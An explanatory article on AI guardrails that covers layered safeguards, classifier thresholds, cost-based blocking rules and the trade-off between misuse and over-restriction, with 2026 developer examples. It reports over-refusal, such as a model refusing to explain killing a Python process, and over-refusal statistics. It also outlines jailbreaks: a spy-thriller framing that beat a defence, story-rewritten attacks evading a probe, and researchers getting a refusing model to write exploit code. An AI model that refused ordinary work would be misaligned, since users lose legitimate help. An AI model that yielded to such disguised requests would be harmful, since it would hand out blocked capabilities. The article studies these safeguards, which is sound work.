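# AI guardrails: resistance to misuse and the cost of over-restriction

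## What guardrails are and how they fail

Guardrails, or safeguards, are measures that restrict what an AI system will do for its users. Developers apply them mainly to large language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. An OpenAI model, for example, should write a business plan for a tobacco company if a user asks for one, but should refuse to help with a bomb. Both examples come from *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's commentary on the document that sets out how its models should behave.

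Some writers use "guardrail" only for filters outside the model. *SoK*, a survey of defences by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), counts only external mechanisms that monitor and control a conversation. A broader definition also includes what a developer trains into the model itself. This definition suits deployed products better because their makers use external mechanisms and training together.

Guardrails fail when they let misuse through or block legitimate work. Avoiding both failures is hard, in large part because a request reveals little about the person who sent it.

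### One request on its way through the system

A user might paste in the code of an online shop and ask for its security flaws. The shop's owner could ask this to fix the flaws, and a thief could ask it in the same words to break in.

The developer sets out what it permits before the request arrives. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits looking for vulnerabilities in a system without the owner's authorisation, but allows research on one's own systems or with the owner's consent. Whether the policy permits this request therefore depends on who owns the shop, which the pasted code does not establish. The policy binds users and guides the people who build the other layers, but it cannot block a request by itself.

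When a user reaches the model through another company's product, that company (the "operator") has usually supplied a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of the character and conduct it wants from its models, allows operators to confine the model to one line of business or loosen its defaults as far as the usage policy allows. A system prompt that describes the users as skilled professionals should make the model more willing to give specialised information, and one that warns of emotionally vulnerable users should make it more careful. OpenAI's models follow a similar ranking, in which some rules apply regardless of what operators and users write. A system prompt supplies context that the user's message lacks, but the model cannot check whether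 that context is true.

The next layer is the model's own behaviour, which is trained to decline some requests and answer others. The model can give a full answer, a partial one, an answer with a warning, or a refusal, which is a wider choice than any other layer has. It works from the whole conversation but cannot verify who is writing. Askell and colleagues therefore want the model to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the reply that serves the whole group best. This makes choosing a reply more like setting a rule than judging one person. They add that the model is "not the only safeguard against misuse" and need not behave like the last line of defence.

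Classifiers are separate AI systems, usually smaller than the model they protect, that judge whether a conversation should be blocked. Some check the request before it reaches the model, which avoids the computation needed to write an answer if the request is blocked. Others check the answer before it reaches the user, so they can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent. Some use the model's internal activity between these two points. Each classifier typically covers one kind of harm, such as malware, and blocks the conversation when its score passes a set threshold.

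Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that can steer a reply by adding instructions to the system prompt, and that stop a reply altogether only in a narrow set of cases. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and a blocked request may go to a less capable model instead (a "fallback"). Whether Fable 5 answers the shop's owner depends partly on how well hidden the flaws are. Anthropic aims to block searches for flaws that other widely available models would miss, and to allow many searches for easier ones.

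The last layer reviews usage after the model has replied. One request for a shop's flaws means little, but forty requests about forty different shops in a week look like preparation for theft. To find such patterns, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together. It can then warn the account holder or close the account. For Fable 5 and models of similar or greater capability, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for its Astra model, describes a related measure in which the model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk. This kind of review comes too late to prevent the first harmful answer, but it can prevent later ones.

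Developers call the combination defence in depth. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the guardrail returns "allow" and the model still produces harmful content. Each added layer is another check the attacker must get past, but it can also wrongly block harmless requests. If three layers each wrongly block 1 in 100 harmless requests, independently of one another, together they will block nearly 3 in 100.

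### The two errors

The standard example of a guardrail that blocks too much is a refusal to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a running program written in the Python programming language. One model tested in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) answered that "Killing a Python process is not something I can assist with". *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of test questions for finding needless refusals, pairs the phrase with a harmful one, "kill a person". The pairing shows whether a model responds to the meaning of a question or only to an alarming word.

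Such a refusal is a false positive, meaning that the safeguard blocks a request or an answer that the policy allows. When the model itself refuses, rather than a classifier around it, the error is called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes over-refusal to safety training. When developers strengthen a model's tendency to reject toxic prompts, the model may also reject more of the harmless prompts that resemble them.

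A false negative is the opposite error, in which the safeguard lets through something the policy is meant to block. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt that caused one. The prompt presented a request for ways to make "disruptive materials" as a document for a spy thriller, and it got past a defence that other researchers had built against such attempts. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should have blocked. Some jailbreaks release a single behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works across most of the harmful requests in a domain and is therefore far more valuable to an attacker. False negatives can also occur without a jailbreak, because classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content that nobody has disguised, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

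### Errors and badly drawn policies

Both definitions take the policy as given. But a safeguard can work exactly as its makers intended and still block too much if the policy itself is too broad.

Anthropic's handling of biology shows the difference between a classifier error and a policy choice. The company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it feared that the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company later narrowed the block. Its staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should stop, consulted experts, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. A patient who wants help with a lab result should now get an answer, and if the classifier still blocks the question, that is an error that further training may fix.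 But Anthropic decided to keep blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would block a virologist's professional question. The virologist would need either a change of policy or trusted access, which means looser safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

A company's classifiers may also block work that its written policy permits. Penetration testers are specialists whom firms hire to attack their own systems. Anthropic's usage policy permits this work if the system's owner has authorised it. But in its mid-2026 description of Fable 5's cyber classifiers, Anthropic listed penetration testing among the activities it expected to block until it could better limit access to known good actors. It therefore tells users that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". To the tester, this is over-restriction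 even if the classifier worked as intended. A developer may also deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Anthropic still counts those blocks as false positives because it would prefer to allow the requests.

Policies can also be too narrow. Röttger and colleagues found that a 2023 model from the French company Mistral complied with even the most unsafe of their prompts, and they told the company. Mistral responded with a note that the model was intentionally unmoderated, and supplied a version with a guardrail prompt. The model's answers had not broken any of Mistral's rules, so the remedy was to write a rule rather than repair a filter.

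Outsiders can tell these cases apart only if the developer publishes what it intends. OpenAI says it publishes its specification partly so that readers can judge whether a given behaviour is "a bug or a feature".

### Robustness

A developer can estimate the rate of false positives from a sample of ordinary traffic, because ordinary users do not look for questions that a safeguard handles badly. Attackers do look for them, so average accuracy is a poor guide to robustness, which is how well a safeguard holds up against people trying to defeat it. If a classifier stops 9,990 of 10,000 harmful test prompts, its accuracy on them is 99.9 per cent, but an attacker who discovers one of the other ten can reuse it, vary it and pass it on.

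Wang and colleagues express the attacker's aim as a formula:

sup over P of Pr[JUDGE(R, G) = True]

Here P is a prompt, R is the model's response to it, which varies by chance from one attempt to the next, and G is the attacker's harmful goal. JUDGE tests whether the response meets that goal. "Sup" means the highest value that any possible prompt can reach, whereas a measure of accuracy would average over a fixed list. Testing known attacks therefore shows only that the true figure is at least as bad as the worst result so far. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise notes that even adaptive attacks with full access to the model and its defence give only an upper bound on its worst-case robustness.

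A defence can perform much worse against attacks adapted to it than its original evaluation suggested. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The original evaluations had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

Researchers disagree about how robust a defence should be. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power and call a defence robust only if no adaptive attack beats it. Anthropic considers full robustness "probably impossible" for any AI model, and says it aims to make the remaining jailbreaks take so much time and resources that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. A claim that a defence cannot be broken should meet the stricter standard. For a decision about releasing a model, the time and resources an attack requires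 are more informative, but they are harder to establish because they depend on who is attacking and how much they value what they would gain.

### The question and the main answers to it

Röttger and colleagues observe that a model that refused every prompt would be perfectly harmless and completely useless. For a given domain and model, let M(s) be the expected harm from misuse under safeguard setting s, once attackers have adapted to it, and let L(s) be the value of the legitimate work that s prevents. The practical question is whether any setting satisfies both M(s) ≤ m and L(s) ≤ l, where m is the most harm that is tolerable and l is the largest acceptable loss of legitimate work. A setting covers the whole system, including who gets access, and not just one classifier's threshold. The limits m and l are value judgements and cannot be determined by testing.

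The right level of restriction can differ by domain because some harms are much larger than others. Askell and colleagues hold that the model should decline some tasks even if only one user in a million would use them to cause harm, and may carry out others even if most people asking have bad intentions. The right level can also differ by model because a safeguard prevents harm only where the model offers uplift, meaning help beyond what a malicious user could get elsewhere.

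One approach is to restrict first and loosen later. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, accepting "overly broad safeguards" in biology and chemistry so that it could release the model sooner, and intended to narrow them later. The opposing view is that restriction mainly hurts defenders and researchers, who lose a tool while determined attackers find another. OpenAI concedes that extra checks can slow or stop legitimate defensive work, but the argument also depends on what tools attackers can get elsewhere.

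Others expect better design to remove most of the conflict. The 2023 XSTest results offer some early support for this view. OpenAI's GPT-4 complied with nearly all the safe prompts and refused all but one of the unsafe ones, while Meta's Llama 2 refused many safe ones. But the prompts were single sentences with a clear right answer, and nobody was trying to disguise them.

The most pessimistic position is that no filter is enough for some capabilities. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski make a mild version of this case in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*. They argue that filters used by businesses miss harms that depend on context, and their concern is legal liability. The severe version concerns capabilities such as weapons design, where one successful jailbreak could be catastrophic, so making attacks harder may not be enough. If it isn't, developers should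 keep such capabilities out of general release.

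## How strictness is set and what it costs

### From a score to two error rates

A classifier's score usually lies between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Google DeepMind built to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Its classifier is a probe, a small program that reads the internal activity of the model it protects.

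Harmless and harmful requests overlap in their scores. A student's question about how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax may score higher than a thief's carefully worded request. Every threshold therefore produces some errors, which two rates describe:

false positive rate = harmless requests blocked / all harmless requests

false negative rate = harmful requests let through / all harmful requests

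Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful requests, with these invented results:

| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 40 | 0.2% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 15 | 2% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 150 | 3 | 15% | 3% |

Each row is one possible setting of the same classifier. Plotting the results for every threshold gives a curve. *Cost Curves* (2006) describes the usual version, the ROC plot, which has the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful cases caught on the vertical axis. A perfect classifier would reach the top left corner, where it catches everything harmful and blocks nothing else.

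Many filters use a threshold of 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety filters in Southeast Asian languages, tried other thresholds on three filters. Two did best at around 0.1. Changing the threshold had little effect on the third, a general-purpose model instructed to act as a filter. It flagged too much at most settings, and its operator could do little to adjust its strictness.

Developers can also choose the threshold by which error they most want to avoid. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) compares a threshold that gives the best overall balance of the two errors with one anchored to the lowest score of any known harmful example. The second is meant to catch every known example, no matter how many harmless requests it blocks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead set thresholds so that each classifier refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a collection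 of real chatbot conversations, and then compare how well the classifiers resist attack. The comparison would mean little without a fixed refusal rate, since any classifier looks robust if it blocks enough requests.

### Moving along the curve and moving the curve

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Kramár and colleagues measured this when they changed the weight given to missed attacks in choosing the threshold. With a low weight, their probe wrongly flagged 0.21% of ordinary coding requests and missed 16.71% of plainly worded attacks. They considered that too many misses and multiplied the weight by five. The same probe design then wrongly flagged 0.7% of the coding requests and missed 8.58% of the attacks.

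Rewriting a filter's instructions can have the same effect. The DeepMind team also used Gemini models as classifiers and gave them nine sets of instructions. Versions with fewer false positives had more misses, at a roughly constant rate, and none beat the original on both measures.

A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once. When the team replaced a simple probe with a more elaborate design, wrong flags on ordinary coding requests fell from 1.05% to 0.7% and missed attacks fell from 13.69% to 8.58%. On very long inputs, the new design missed 3% of attacks, compared with 99% for the simple probe, but it flagged more harmless traffic (1.23%, up from 0.5%).

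Cunningham and colleagues found a similar improvement when they let a classifier read the model's answer together with the request. This roughly halved both the share of production traffic refused and the rate at which testers found serious jailbreaks, though the comparison of jailbreak rates is based on only 13 jailbreaks for the old system and 2 for the new.

False positives can also fall because the developer has changed the policy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and attributes part of the drop to a decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities. The drop benefits users, but it does not show how much the classifier has improved. Measuring that would require comparing the false positive and false negative rates of the old and new classifiers under the same policy.

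### Why nearly every block is an error

A classifier can have low error rates even when most of the exchanges it blocks are harmless. The table shows this for a hypothetical classifier that detects 95% of harmful exchanges and screens a million exchanges, ten of them harmful. It compares two false positive rates, which are close to the refusal rates that Cunningham and colleagues give for a newer and an older Anthropic system.

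| | Rate of 0.05% | Rate of 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless exchanges blocked | about 500 | about 3,800 |
| Harmful exchanges blocked, on average | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1.9% | 0.25% |
| Harmless exchanges blocked, as a proportion | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 263 |

The lower false positive rate blocks about 3,300 fewer harmless exchanges, which matters a great deal to the people who sent them. But nearly every block in both columns is still an error, because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one. For half of its blocks to be correct, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 105,000.

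The share of blocks that are correct depends heavily on how common misuse is. If 1,000 of the million exchanges were harmful, about two-thirds of the blocks made by the classifier with the 0.05% rate would be correct.

Test sets often contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, so they overstate how often a classifier's alerts would be correct where harmful examples are rarer. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) gives an example from another field, detecting flaws in automated software workflows. On a balanced test set, 88% of one tool's alerts were correct. If only one case in ten were a real flaw, 46% would be correct at the same error rates. The error rates may also change with the data. The tool's false positive rate rose from 9.47% on the main benchmark to 14.86% on a separate set of historical workflows.

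A block is therefore weak evidence that a user meant harm, but blocking may still be worthwhile. A filter that stops 9.5 harmful exchanges and makes 500 wrong blocks is better than no filter if a missed harmful exchange does more than about 53 times as much harm as a wrong block. With 3,800 wrong blocks, a miss would have to do 400 times as much harm.

### The cost rule

This comparison of costs can also settle what to do with a single request. Let p be the probability that the request is harmful, given everything the system knows about it. Let C_block be the cost of blocking a harmless request and C_miss the cost of missing a harmful one, and suppose for simplicity that correct decisions cost nothing. Then:

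expected cost of blocking = (1 − p) × C_block

expected cost of allowing = p × C_miss

Blocking is the cheaper choice when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_block. Solving for p gives the rule:

block when p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this threshold for decisions between two options. The threshold depends only on the ratio between the cost of missing a harmful request and the cost of blocking a harmless one. If the two costs are equal, the system should block any request that is more likely harmful than not. As the relative cost of a miss rises, the system should also block some requests that are probably harmless.

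Elkan's example is a bank that must approve or refuse a credit card payment. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudster gains it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving an honest one earns 2% of it. For a $1,000 payment, refusing an honest customer is therefore $40 worse than approving, and approving a fraudster is $1,020 worse than refusing. The bank should refuse if the chance of fraud exceeds 40/1,060, or about 4%. For a $100 payment, the threshold is about 15%.

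Other researchers have applied the same rule to security. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses it to decide which alerts a company's security analysts should examine. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) uses it to block planted documents before an AI model reads them, and treats the cost ratio as a "governance input", which the people responsible for the system have to supply. It tries ratios from 1 to 20, but the ratios for catastrophic misuse could be far larger:

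| Cost of a miss, relative to a wrong block | Block when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.0001% |

In the example of a million exchanges, the average exchange has a 0.001% chance of being harmful. Once a miss is more than about 100,000 times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold for blocking falls below that average. The system should then block any request it knows nothing about and allow only those that look safer than average.

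Anthropic applied this reasoning to Fable 5's near-total block on biology questions, since misuse in that field "could potentially be catastrophic". Askell and colleagues apply it to the model's own refusals. They want the model to withhold real help with weapons capable of mass killing, even from someone who is probably working on a vaccine. They also recommend, in some cases, declining a task because one user in a million would misuse it. This fits the cost rule only if a miss is about a million times as harmful as a wrong refusal.

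Kramár and colleagues finally chose weights that count the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. Because even a small error rate on ordinary traffic affects an enormous number of requests, this does not mean that a single wrong block counts more than a single miss. If one request in 100,000 were harmful, their weighting would treat one miss as about 10,000 times as bad as one wrong block.

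If blocked requests go to a weaker model, the user still gets an answer. This lowers C_block, which lowers the threshold for blocking and makes strictness easier to justify.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule needs a probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of harm only if about 80% of the requests with that score turn out to be harmful. Even a score that was accurate on the training data will be wrong if harmful requests are rarer in real use. Elkan proves how to correct for this, and the correction is simplest in terms of odds:

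p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

Here b is the share of harmful examples in the training data and b′ is the share in real use. Suppose half the training examples were harmful and the classifier assigns a request a 99% probability of being harmful. In traffic with ten harmful exchanges per million, the corrected probability is about 0.1%.

Elkan also suggests finding the right threshold by experiment when a classifier ranks cases correctly but gives poor probabilities. This works when there are enough examples near the threshold. It cannot work for a threshold of one in a million, because nobody has enough labelled traffic to check whether requests at that score are harmful once in a million or once in ten thousand.

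The costs are even less certain. No developer can reliably estimate the harm from one missed request about a pathogen, and when C_miss is very large, a tenfold error in it produces a tenfold error in the threshold. The harm from wrong blocks is also hard to estimate. Askell and colleagues count poor answers to medical, legal and financial questions among the results of excessive caution, and some of those will harm the user much more than others. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* assumes that costs depend on where the filter is used and are the same for every document there, which is hard to defend for a chatbot that answers questions about both chemotherapy and film plots.

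Attackers can also change p by rewording their requests once they learn what the classifier blocks. Elkan's correction doesn't account for this, because it assumes that harmful requests look the same as before and only their share has changed. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous biological work as ordinary research. In the DeepMind tests, the selected probe missed 8.58% of plainly worded attacks but 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, at the same threshold. As such rewriting spreads, a low score becomes weaker evidence that a request is harmless, and a threshold that was right when the developer set it becomes too loose.

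### The safety margin

Developers can prepare for some of this by blocking more than they think is dangerous. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: clearly benign; probably benign, with a small chance of being harmful; ambiguous, such as a search for security flaws; and clearly harmful, such as a request to build a chain of exploits. The company wants to block the last two groups and uses the probably benign group as a safety margin.

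The margin catches some harmful requests that the classifier has scored too low. It also limits what a weak jailbreak can achieve. Suppose dangerous requests score at least 0.7 and a certain disguise lowers any score by 0.3. A dangerous request that normally scores 0.7 would then score 0.4, so it would get through with a threshold of 0.5 but be blocked with a threshold of 0.2. The disguise would still get a request that normally scores 0.4 past the lower threshold, but that request was in the margin and probably harmless.

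Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and counts a case from June 2026 as one. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor, but the comparison with weaker models is good evidence for its view. It then trained a stricter classifier to block the technique, which also caused more false alarms in routine coding.

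In practice, disguises lower some scores more than others. A jailbreak that makes a dangerous request look clearly innocent will get past any margin short of a complete block, so a wide margin protects much less against universal jailbreaks than against minor ones.

How wide the margin should be depends on the model and the classifier. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable in cybersecurity, so a harmful request that the classifier missed could do more damage. A more accurate classifier allows a narrower margin because it is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and so blocks fewer harmless requests that resemble them.

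False-positive statistics can also leave out blocks within the margin. In June 2026 Anthropic counted these blocks as false positives, but in its later account of Fable 5.1 it defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block" and discusses the margin separately. Under the later definition, a developer could widen the margin, block more harmless requests, and still report fewer false positives.

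### Whether the trade-off holds across models

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that any attempt to reduce the harmful content that gets through will necessarily make the system less useful or less usable. They count both false positives and delay as losses of usability.

They tested 22 configurations, including commercial filters, open classifiers and general-purpose models used as filters, on five sets of mostly harmless prompts and five sets of attacks. Some results fit the hypothesis well. When they asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to reason step by step before judging, its score on one set of attacks rose from 0.778 to 0.895, where 1 is perfect, but its score on harmless prompts that sound harmful fell from 0.963 to 0.821. Microsoft's Azure filter scored 1.000 on those harmless prompts and 0.010 on one set of attacks, so it was apparently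 letting nearly everything through.

But "No Free Lunch with Guardrails" also reports results that contradict a literal reading of its title, that every improvement involves a trade-off. With more detailed instructions, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched or beat OpenAI's moderation filter on all ten sets, though it took a fraction of a second longer. Enkrypt AI's filter beat Guardrails AI's on all ten and was faster. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, so the second comparison deserves some suspicion.

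A larger comparison, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026), found almost no relation between the two errors. It audited 21 models whose weights anyone can download, using XSTest, OR-Bench (harmless prompts that sound dangerous), ToxiGen (hate speech about particular groups) and BOLD (mostly harmless prompts about people). Two of the audited models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, labelled each of the over 7.1 million answers as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The main analysis used the Llama model's labels.

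Across the models, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.032, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and −1 a perfect trade-off. The results on OR-Bench show how widely the models differed:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
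| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the two errors are independent and that a high refusal rate is poor evidence of safety. Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B look like opposite ends of a trade-off, but Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures and Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both.

The second conclusion is sound, but the claim of independence is too strong. The correlation of −0.032 matches the OR-Bench results alone, and removing one model, Airavata, changes it to about −0.40. With only 20 models left, even that could be chance, so the data neither establish nor rule out a trade-off across models.

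Noisy labels may also hide a relation. The two judges' results correlated almost perfectly on over-refusal (0.990) but poorly on harmful compliance (0.356). For Llama-3.1-8B, the harmful compliance rate was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other.

Even a true correlation of zero would be compatible with a strict trade-off inside every model. Suppose each model has a level of strictness, s, and a level of skill at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, q. In the simplest version:

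over-refusal = s − q

harmful compliance = −s − q

For a model of fixed skill, greater strictness raises over-refusal and lowers harmful compliance by the same amount. Across models, the covariance of the two errors is the variance in skill minus the variance in strictness. If models differ as much in skill as in strictness, the correlation is zero. A very unskilled model such as Airavata raises the correlation, which would explain why removing Airavata makes it more negative.

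Experiments on single systems do find the trade-off. Besides the DeepMind results, *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports it in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Across training methods, safety and helpfulness had a strong negative correlation (R² = 0.77), and training for both at once only produced another point on the same line. The researchers were surprised that training did not find a better combination, because their training data included output from models that scored well on both, often simply by gathering information and offering the user clear options before acting.

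The audit's harmful and harmless prompts were also fairly easy to tell apart, at least for the best models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) tests models on national security and public safety questions, with Korean and international versions, but none of the models it tested, including versions of Claude and GPT, kept harmful compliance below 15% while also keeping over-refusal below 2%. Open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Mistral tended to refuse little and comply more with harmful requests. Solar Open, a Korean model, complied with few harmful requests but refused about 19% of the harmless ones.

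## Requests that serve both good and harmful ends

A better classifier makes fewer errors of both kinds, but some errors remain however well it interprets a request. A system that judges only the text has to treat the online shop's owner and the thief alike, because they send the same words.

Suppose 100 people send the same message and 5 of them mean harm. Answering everyone produces 5 errors and refusing everyone produces 95. No rule based on the text alone can be expected to do better than 5. More generally, if p(x) is the share of people sending text x who mean harm, then:

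lowest possible error rate on x = min(p(x), 1 − p(x))

Statisticians call the average of this figure over all texts the Bayes error. A larger classifier or more training data cannot reduce it, because doing so requires information from outside the text, such as proof that the sender owns the shop.

### Vaccines, venom and software flaws

Many requests about biology can serve both good and harmful ends. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, researchers isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Anthropic uses both examples to explain why it is hard to tell beneficial biology from harmful biology. A question about growing a virus or purifying a toxin could come from either kind of project.

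A test for dangerous skills can look like medical research. Before releasing Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic asked it to predict which of 1,000 altered versions of a virus's outer shell would assemble properly. The virus is harmless, and doctors use it to deliver gene therapy. Anthropic treats success on this test as an early sign that a model could help design new biological weapons, but gene therapists need the same skill.

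In software, defenders who want to fix flaws and attackers who want to exploit them both need to find vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone make a program do what it should not. Once a defender has published a fix and users have installed it, knowing about the flaw is of little use to an attacker. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure of flaws helps defenders more than attackers. The case for openness is weaker in biology, because a discovery that makes a pathogen more dangerous usually does not come with a matching fix.

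### Moussouris's argument

Katie Moussouris founded Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle vulnerability reports. She argued against blocking this work in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, written in June 2026 after the US government restricted Fable 5 over the jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reported.

Anthropic had shown her the researchers' paper. By her account, they took open-source code with known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked several Claude models to review it for security issues. Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to fix the code, and through several manual steps turned the output into scripts that tested the fixes. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

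1. Defenders work in a loop: they find a flaw, fix it and test the fix.
2. All three steps draw on the same capability. A model cannot fix a flaw that it has not located, and a good test of a fix usually has to trigger the flaw in the old version, as an attack would.
3. A developer therefore cannot remove the capability without making the model worse at fixing flaws and checking the fixes.
4. Attackers can use other models, including foreign and open-weight ones, many of which will match Fable 5 within months.
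5. Restricting the model therefore harms defenders and does little to stop attackers.

The first premise is a fair description of security work. The second is convincing for the three steps she names, but it doesn't cover everything an attacker does. An attacker usually needs a working exploit, code that uses a flaw to take control of a program or steal data. Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 suggest that finding flaws and exploiting them are partly separate skills. With safeguards off, Opus 5 found at least a crash in 79.4% of the open-source targets in one test, and the stronger Mythos 5 did so in 80%. But Opus 5 produced only 4 complete exploits, while Mythos 5 produced 13. In a test on the Firefox browser, Opus 5 wrote a full exploit in 131 of 250 attempts and Mythos 5 in 221.

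The third premise is true when a developer removes a capability from the model, but a classifier leaves the capability in place, so the developer can still offer it to defenders after checking their identity. Moussouris answers in her July follow-up, *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, that most of the organisations that need the help will never qualify for Mythos. This is a serious objection to how developers restrict access, but it does not show that they cannot restrict it without damaging the model.

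Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the task and the date. It held for the flaws in the Amazon report, which several weaker models could also find. But where attackers will need some months to catch up, the premise supports a temporary restriction better than it supports no restriction. Anthropic says in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that early access gave selected organisations time to fix flaws before similar models reached malicious actors.

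Moussouris also draws on her experience with the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and dual-use technology. In 2013 it added controls on "intrusion software" that were worded so broadly that they also covered incident response and vulnerability reporting. She served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating the controls and eventually won exemptions for defensive work. This is good evidence that broad rules restrict defensive work, but the remedy was to narrow the controls rather than abolish them.

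Moussouris similarly wrote in July that "not all guardrails need to go", only those most likely to obstruct defenders and drive up computing costs. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts signed an open letter on the same side. Moussouris said her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon paper, so their support is evidence about the model's value to defenders, not about what the researchers had done.

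### Tasks that favour the attacker

Anthropic agrees that all security skills are dual-use. Its reply is that some of them help attackers far more than defenders. After restoring access to Fable 5, Anthropic published a list of what the model's cyber classifiers should do:

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, evading security software, sabotaging power or water supplies | Block |
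| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, debugging, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

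The reply works well for ransomware, since few defenders need a program that encrypts someone's files for extortion. It works less well for other prohibited tasks. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly practise evading security software and copying data out of a network to test whether their defences would detect it. It prohibits both anyway because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks. The imbalance between attackers and defenders is therefore only part of the test, because the severity of the harm can outweigh a real defensive use.

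For the high-risk group, Anthropic says that legitimate work differs from harmful work in who is doing it and what authorisation they have. A classifier usually cannot establish either from a conversation, so Anthropic blocks both legitimate and harmful users. This amounts to accepting the false positives in the earlier example of 100 identical messages.

### Source code and compiled programs

The material a user supplies sometimes gives a clue about who they are. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into a file of machine instructions called a binary. Many companies distribute only the binary. Someone with the source code often works on the program, while someone with only the binary is often examining somebody else's product.

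Anthropic used this difference in the classifiers for Opus 5. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, they let the model find vulnerabilities in source code but block searches for them in binaries, which Anthropic considers "more likely to be associated with malicious actors". The classifiers also block penetration testing and writing exploits. Programmers can still have the model find and fix a flaw, which is much of what Moussouris asked for.

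Anthropic expected these classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. According to Anthropic's system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, the one notable difference between the two models' cyber classifiers is that these classifiers permit searches of source code. That difference probably accounts for much of the reduction. The 85% figure does not measure any misuse that the looser rule allows.

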